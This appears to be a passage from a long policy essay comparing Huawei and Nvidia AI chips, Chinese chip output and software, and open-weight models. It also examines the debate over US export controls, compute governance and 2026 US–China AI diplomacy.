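Both companies have since replaced these systems, and the calculation now looks much worse for Huawei. Huawei says each cabinet of its new cluster, the Atlas 950, has 64 chips, runs at 58.8 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and uses about 100 kilowatts. The full cluster has 8,192 chips in 128 of these cabinets, plus 32 cabinets for communication, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 chips, each running at 17.5 petaflops. A company blog post, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, puts the rack's power use at 190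 to 230 kilowatts, close to what Nvidia's own figures for a whole data centre imply.

| | Huawei Atlas 950, full size | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 72 |
| × speed per chip | 0.92 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| = total speed | about 7,500 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Power | about 12,800 kW | 190–230 kW |
| Power ÷ total speed | 1.7 kW per petaflop | 0.15–0.18 kW per petaflop |

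The Huawei cluster is six times as fast as the Nvidia rack, but six Nvidia racks, with 432 chips in total, would match it using about a tenth of the electricity. The gap in electricity use is slightly larger than this, because the comparison leaves out the power for the communication cabinets. The largest version on Huawei's product page has only 1,024 chips, which makes it slower than a single Nvidia rack.

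The gap is smaller for some kinds of work. Nvidia designed Rubin for short numbers, and with longer, 16-bit numbers Huawei needs only four to five times as much electricity per calculation. When a model is writing out an answer, memory speed often matters more than calculation speed, and Huawei needs two to three times as much electricity for the same memory speed. All these figures are based on theoretical maximum speeds. Huawei's chips probably lose more of their speed in practice than Nvidia's, because they have to share connections across a large cluster.

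China can still afford to use more electricity to make up for weaker chips. Running the full cluster for a year would cost about $9 million at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while its chips would cost about $164 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. China's real shortage is of chips. The 320,000 better 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size clusters. Together, these would be about 60% as fast as one project with 27,500 Rubin chips that Nvidia is working on in Japan.

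The new clusters are also only just coming into use. Huawei planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters online from 30 September in China and from 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster built from the better version of the chip began operating in mid-November, for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

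### Total output

An often-repeated estimate that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027 needs correcting. It appears in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which took the figures from McGuire. Of his two scenarios, they match the one he called "very aggressive", which assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median scenario assumed half as many chips, which halves the percentages.

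McGuire's aggressive scenario was more accurate for 2025, since Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips that year. Its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between the two scenarios. To compare total compute, Epoch AI converted each chip into the number of H100s with the same speed. Huawei's production equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's, or at most about 6% given the uncertainty. Nvidia makes only four times as many chips, so most of the gap comes from its chips being faster.

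McGuire uses his figures to argue for keeping the export controls, but Epoch AI's separate model of memory supply gives a similar result. Neither estimate covers all of China. Epoch AI assumes Huawei makes about 80% of the country's AI compute, with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others making the rest, so the national total would be nearer 5% of Nvidia's. The American total is also higher than Nvidia's, since Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

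Huawei looks much stronger when measured by its share of the Chinese market. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. But a domestic company's share also rises when its customers cannot get the foreign product, so these figures are little help in judging whether China has enough chips.

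Huawei's position relative to Nvidia could get worse before it improves. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it would make only 12–18% as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia will make in 2028. TechNode reports that Huawei has since brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. That could help Huawei sooner than Epoch AI expected, if it can get enough memory.

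### Programming software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that Nvidia has been refining since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

China's shortage of Nvidia chips may help it most in this layer. CUDA improved because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and reported what broke. Chinese companies that have to use Ascend chips can now do the same for CANN. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and connected it to PyTorch, an open-source toolkit from the US that most AI developers already know. It also designed the 950 to run programs more like Nvidia's chips do, which should make code easier to move across.

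### Models and the chips behind them

China has come closest to the frontier in AI models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which was published a week before K3.1 Pro was released. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so China is further behind the true frontier.

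Foreign hardware made much of this possible. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800 chips (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Moonshot also used H800s to train Kimi K2, an earlier Kimi model, according to the model's technical report. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023.

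Training a large model on Chinese chips is possible. In May 2025 Huawei described how it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. But Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer does. Epoch AI finds that other Chinese developers are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

Chinese companies can replace Nvidia's chips more easily for running a finished model than for training one, because they can spread the work of running it over many weaker chips. Huawei has run DeepSeek's R1 on a CloudMatrix cluster, and it designed one version of its 950 chip for the stage when a model reads the user's request, because slow memory matters less then. A Chinese model can therefore run entirely on Chinese chips even if its developer needed American ones to train it.

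Some American companies allege that Chinese developers also depend on American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models. In material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek replied that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included OpenAI's output, although some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Account records could show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved its models.

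### The science in Chinese patents

Another way to measure self-reliance is to trace where Chinese inventors get their ideas. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) does this for 6.7 million Chinese invention patents. Chen and Esposito picked out scientific phrases from machine translations of each patent's title and abstract, then looked for them in earlier research papers from around the world. They divided the credit for each phrase among the countries that had produced the papers containing it. Citations were of little use because those in Chinese patents favour Chinese-language papers.

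China's share of the credit rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. When Chen and Esposito counted only papers in leading journals, China's lead in 2025 was narrower, at 27% to 22%. In AI and semiconductors, Chinese patents now share more phrases with Chinese papers than with American ones. The United States still led slightly in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

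Chen and Esposito also checked which country had used each phrase first. Among phrases more than ten years old, 41% came from the United States and 3% from China. Among newer ones, China's share had risen from 7% to 46%, and the American share had fallen from 21% to 12%. So Chinese inventors still build on older, largely foreign ideas, but many of the new ideas they use are Chinese.

A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor learned anything from a paper. China also publishes far more papers than it did in 2000, so its share would have risen somewhat even if inventors had not changed what they read. The collection of papers ends in January 2024, so the results for the latest patents miss the most recent research. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the growth, because it is so large, but they make the exact percentages less certain than the upward trend.

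Chen and Esposito conclude that the United States is losing its power to slow China by restricting access to science. Their conclusion does not apply to restrictions on machines and components. Anyone who can read a published idea can use it, but a chip factory needs thousands of specialised machines and materials, and engineers who have learned by experience how to keep defects down. Chinese semiconductor patents now draw more on Chinese papers than on American ones, yet SMIC still cannot get an EUV machine, and Huawei still uses Korean memory in some of its chips.

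## What does Chinese self-reliance mean for AI competition?

Critics of American export controls argue that Washington confirmed Xi's warning and gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Supporters reply that China was already trying to replace American technology and would have continued anyway, and that a shortage of compute is slowing it down.

### Do the controls speed China up or slow it down?

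ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, describes how the controls could backfire. Chinese chipmakers have more reason to develop their own chips if China might lose access to Nvidia's, and companies that can no longer buy from Nvidia buy from the Chinese chipmakers instead. Those orders then help the chipmakers improve their chips, as Chinese state orders do. Ningrong Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, gives two precedents. China built its own satellite navigation system after the Taiwan crisis of 1996, and its own space station after American law kept it out of the international one.

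Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a leading supporter of the controls, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. McGuire makes a similar case at the Council on Foreign Relations. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, and without the best chipmaking machines, Chinese factories cannot easily make up the shortfall. Supporters can also point to the 2006 plan and the 2014 chip fund, which predate the controls on AI chips by years. If China was going to build its own chips anyway, selling it Nvidia's would only have given it more compute in the meantime.

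Both sides include companies with money at stake. Jensen Huang argued for chip sales to China while running Nvidia, which would make those sales. Long (2025) estimates in *Decoupling Risks*, a study for ITIF, that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if the chip trade with China stopped completely. On the other side, Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

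The best evidence that export controls stimulate innovation comes from a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that imported the restricted goods with firms that imported similar goods just outside the rule. The affected firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, and their patenting by 41.3%. But these figures measure effort, and a firm can spend more on research and file more patents without matching the product it has lost.

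Controls do not always have this effect. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that Korean firms able to make those materials did not increase their research spending. They bought more physical assets instead, perhaps to produce more of what they already knew how to make.

Both sides could be right, because the controls may have made Chinese companies try harder while leaving them with less compute. Huawei's output, at under 4% of Nvidia's, suggests that the extra effort has not yet made up for the loss.

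American export controls do not seem to be the main reason Chinese customers buy from Huawei. When Washington relaxed the controls and H20 sales resumed in 2025, Beijing told customers not to go back to Nvidia. This supports the view that China would protect its chipmakers even without the controls, although Beijing might have been less determined if Washington had never cut off any Chinese companies. China also became the leading producer of solar panels and electric cars without a comparable American ban on the technology.

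The Big Fund's growth does not settle whether US restrictions sped up China's push for self-reliance. Its second round, in 2019, was 47% larger than its first, and its third, after the AI chip controls of 2022, was 69% larger than its second. But Washington had already cut off ZTE and blacklisted Huawei by the second round, so both increases followed US restrictions.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. ICLE asks how soon AI will transform the economy and what chips China will be able to make by then. If the next few years are decisive, denying China compute now matters more than any later benefit to Huawei. A strong Chinese chip industry could matter more if the decisive years are fifteen years away. ITIF also supports restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines, which narrows the disagreement. Those restrictions make it harder for Chinese factories to supply the customers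 they gain from a ban on chips.

A game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, summarised in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), covers both risks. In the model, a rival can respond to controls by innovating or by evading them, and the companies subject to the controls bear the cost of complying. Very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while lax ones let it keep evading them. The best controls lie in between, with well-targeted enforcement and manageable costs for companies. The model does not show whether American controls are too strict. That depends on how much faster China innovates when it loses access, which the two sides dispute.

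### Why neither side can make a believable promise

Washington might slow China's move to domestic chips if it could promise to keep allowing chip sales. But no president can bind the next one, and the Trump administration banned H20 sales to China and then allowed them again within a few months. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that governments now negotiate over export controls in trade deals, which damages the controls' long-term credibility. A Chinese buyer has to assume that a future dispute about tariffs or soybeans could interrupt its chip supply.

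Beijing also cannot credibly promise to remain a customer, because Xi has said since 2013 that China must hold core technology itself. American officials therefore have a reason to use their leverage before it disappears, and China has a reason to end its dependence before they use it. This is a commitment problem, in which both countries might prefer steady trade but neither can trust the other to continue it.

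In a hypothetical example, a Chinese company can run a project on American chips for 100 million yuan or on Chinese chips for 160 million. If the American supply stops partway through, the company will lose 200 million yuan to delays and rewriting software. It should choose Chinese chips if the chance of a cutoff is above 30%, because the expected loss is then greater than the extra 60 million yuan they cost.

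| Stage | Extra cost of Chinese chips | Chance of a cutoff, as the buyer sees it | Expected loss from a cutoff | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 60 million | 5% | 10 million | American |
| Seller bans its best chip | 50 million | 20% | 40 million | American |
| Seller bans the replacement too | 40 million | 35% | 70 million | Chinese |
| Seller lifts both bans | 60 million | 35% | 70 million | Chinese |

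Each ban leaves only worse American chips on sale, so the buyer loses less by choosing Chinese ones. It also makes the buyer expect more bans. Lifting the bans reverses only the first effect. The seller would still have to convince the buyer that the risk of another ban was below 30%, or offer a chip so good that doing without it would cost the buyer more than 70 million yuan.

A government may choose differently from the company, because a cutoff that hits many companies at once also threatens national security. If Beijing puts the loss at 400 million yuan, it will want Chinese chips after the first ban, while the company still prefers American ones. This difference would help explain why Chinese officials discouraged purchases in 2025 while large internet companies kept trying to buy. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models companies that manufacture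 chips for others and finds that the best subsidy for domestic production is low when the risk of disruption is low, and rises with that risk.

### American leverage and separate systems

If more Chinese buyers switch, Washington has less leverage over them. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) explains the drawback of using this kind of leverage. A country can exploit its rivals' dependence on its chipmaking machines by restricting sales, but this reduces the revenue that the machines' makers reinvest to stay ahead, so there is also a reason to sell as many as possible. CEPA, another Washington think tank, cites Turkey as a warning, because it built its own drones and became a competitor after the United States refused to sell it any. China also has leverage, and according to Asia Society, Beijing has retaliated by requiring licenses for exports of rare earths and other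 critical minerals.

The best reply is that leverage achieves nothing if a government never uses it. Drones are also a poor guide to chips, because Turkey could build a good drone from parts that many companies sell, while only ASML sells EUV machines, which it spent decades developing with specialised suppliers. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, but a ten-year delay would still matter a great deal in AI.

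The Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) predicts that the main result of technology denial will be a split in global technology markets, which could leave the targeted countries stronger. This split has partly begun. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that when Washington put a Chinese customer under export controls, that customer's American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls.

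But the split is far from complete. Huawei connected its programming software to PyTorch, an American toolkit, and Chinese factories still buy large numbers of foreign machines. Jin and colleagues find that developers in each country widely use the other's open models. Chinese companies gain little from replacing software that is free, works well and cannot easily be taken away.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

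Open-weight models let a country that is short of chips gain users abroad, because the users supply the hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper modeling when developers should release their weights, notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

Jin and colleagues argue that the controls also made openness more attractive to Chinese developers. They counted forks on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a software project that developers make in order to change it. Around major American policy announcements, the average Chinese project related to language models gained 0.143 extra forks a week, compared with 0.012 for the average American one. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute.

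The difference is large in relative terms but amounts to about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. Many other things were happening in AI at the same time, so the announcements may not have caused all of it. Meta pioneered open-weight models without a shortage of American chips, and both governments were encouraging open-source AI before the main controls. Scarcity is probably one of several reasons for China's openness, along with the chance to win users from better-known rivals.

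It is also unclear how much commercial influence the models have. Chinese and American researchers use them at similar rates, but Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of them in American patents. They argue that companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons. Companies may also use the models less in products, and patent data alone can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

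A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, which is the important difference for safety. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the gap in what ordinary users could do was probably smaller.

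### Racing, and control through chips

If Washington cannot hold China back by withholding supplies, it has to stay ahead by moving faster. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that fear of falling behind leads governments to drop safety rules for a lead that will not last. Abiri cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters of the controls could answer that a shortage of chips in China gives American developers time to be careful. That works only if developers use the time for safety, and they are also racing each other. Abiri's figure also weakens this answer, because developers have little time to be careful if their lead can disappear within months.

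Self-reliance could also weaken proposed efforts to govern AI through control of computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) warns that restricting China's access to computing power encourages a separate supply chain, which would make this kind of governance harder. Today a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments could in principle require them to build in meters that record how much computing a chip has done. Washington could not require such meters in chips that China makes for itself.

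The timing for chip meters is tight. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2026, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough to make them enforceable until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

But Washington may never have had as much power here as these proposals assume. In 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia over a suspected tracking device in the H20, so it would hardly have accepted American meters. Huawei makes most of the AI compute China produces, and Beijing could order it to install meters. Control through chips therefore remains possible under self-reliance, but only with China's consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes trading access to advanced chips for assurances that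 other countries can verify. China has less reason to accept that offer as its own chips improve.

### Xi's call for openness and the September summit

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to Newsday's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). He opposed "overstretching" national security and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) reported that Beijing was also speeding up its drive for self-reliance.

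The two policies are compatible if they apply to different layers of AI. China wants to control the chips it depends on, and it wants other countries to use its models. Xi also combined self-reliance with international cooperation in 2018. His complaint about national security is harder to reconcile with Beijing's order, issued partly on security grounds, that state-funded data centres reject foreign chips.

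Xi's visit to Washington that September produced more on AI safety than on chips. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also launched a wider dialogue on AI but left their technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that they extended their trade truce by only two months, leaving the dispute over technology restrictions for the next round of talks. The summit gave Chinese buyers no lasting assurance about chips, and Washington's rule of 19 November then targeted the compute they rent abroad.

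### The June 2026 directive and other governments

American allies were also cut off from US AI models in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, apparently because of their hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic restored one of the models on 1 July.

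Woodward and Rogoyski draw a conclusion much like Xi's. Access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and the government that controls those models can cut off access within days, even for an ally. But they do not think most countries can follow China's example, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and the cost of training a leading model at least doubles each year. They recommend that countries seek guarantees of access, share regional projects and be able to run models on their own hardware, with open-weight models as a backup.

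There is much less evidence that governments changed course because of the directive. India, France and the United Arab Emirates were already funding national AI programmes, so further spending would not show that the directive influenced them. China had proposed its new AI organisation in July 2025, almost a year before the directive, so the 29 signatures are not good evidence either.

If governments adopt open-weight models as a backup, many will probably choose Chinese ones, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. That could harm their relations with the United States. Ningrong Liu cites an August 2026 Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries they would lose their place in the American-led coalition if they joined China's AI framework.
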